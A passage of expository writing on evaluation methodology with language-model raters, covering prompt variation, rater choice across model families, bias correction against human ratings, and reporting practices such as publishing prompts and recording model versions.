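Using several prompts protects against a lucky or convenient choice of wording. Subasic and colleagues found that scores averaged over five wordings agreed better with people than scores from any single wording did. The spread is as important as the average. In the example with systems A and B, leads of +0.2, −0.2 and +0.1 show that the comparison is undecided. Researchers should choose the prompts before seeing either system's scores, or develop them on texts left out of the comparison. Almog and colleagues registered their plan publicly in advance, so readers can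 check that the main measures were not chosen afterwards.

Repeating an experiment with a rater from another model family shows whether the result depends on the rater. When Kumar and colleagues replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5, feedback from a rater without the material again did harm, lowering the share of requirements met by 9 points. But feedback from a rater with the material improved results by 16 points on questions and 6 points on arithmetic, whereas with Gemini it had barely changed them. If the researchers had used only Gemini, they might have concluded that such feedback is useless for these tasks.

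DeShong and colleagues used five raters and counted one model as better on a quality only if every local rater that had passed an earlier check, and at least one commercial rater, clearly favoured it and no rater clearly favoured the other. Granite scored higher than Qwen in 29 of 35 combinations of rater and quality, but the difference did not meet this rule for any of the seven qualities. Comparing the raters also showed that one commercial rater flagged invented facts where no other rater found any.

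Model raters from different families can still make the same mistakes. The six models in Lyu and colleagues' test of practical ideas apparently shared many errors. Agreement among model raters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with people. Even so, DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of small models from several families followed human ratings better than one large model did.

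A human-rated subsample can reveal errors that all the raters share. Suppose people rate 100 texts from each system, and the model turns out to have scored A's texts 0.5 points too high and B's 0.2 too high. Correcting for this puts A 0.27 behind B instead of 0.03 ahead. If the difference between the model's score and the human score has a standard deviation of 1 across texts, the correction has a standard error of 0.14. A hundred texts per system are therefore enough to reveal a large bias, but too few to show whether a lead of 0.03 is real. Reducing the standard error to 0.015 would take almost 9,000 texts per system. The correction also depends on who does the rating, since experts and crowdworkers can disagree.

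Human ratings can also improve the automatic scores. Ryan and colleagues used about 80 ratings per task. A model drafted new criteria and rubrics, and a program added suitable measures from a collection of 48 existing ones. A regression then gave the most weight to those that best predicted the human ratings. With Qwen3-32B as the rater, Kendall's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.272 to 0.382 on product descriptions and also rose on the other four tasks. With GPT-4o mini, the correlation fell on travel plans from 0.199 to −0.034, though the margin of error was wide. A team that fits scores in this way should set aside some human ratings to check the result.

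Publishing the full prompt allows other people to find mistakes, though it doesn't make any score more accurate. Lango and Dušek published their prompts, so readers can see that the ones for omissions and additions contained instructions about fluency. A description such as "we asked a model to check for omissions" would have hidden the fault. The published prompt should include the rubric, any examples, the order of the texts and whatever the rater saw of the source.

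The name of a rater model may not identify the exact version, because a company can update a model without renaming it. DeShong and colleagues used their commercial raters through the companies' chat interfaces, where the user usually cannot fix the version. A team can still record the date and keep every raw answer. With an open model, the team can name the exact file, so that others can run the same rater on the same texts years later.
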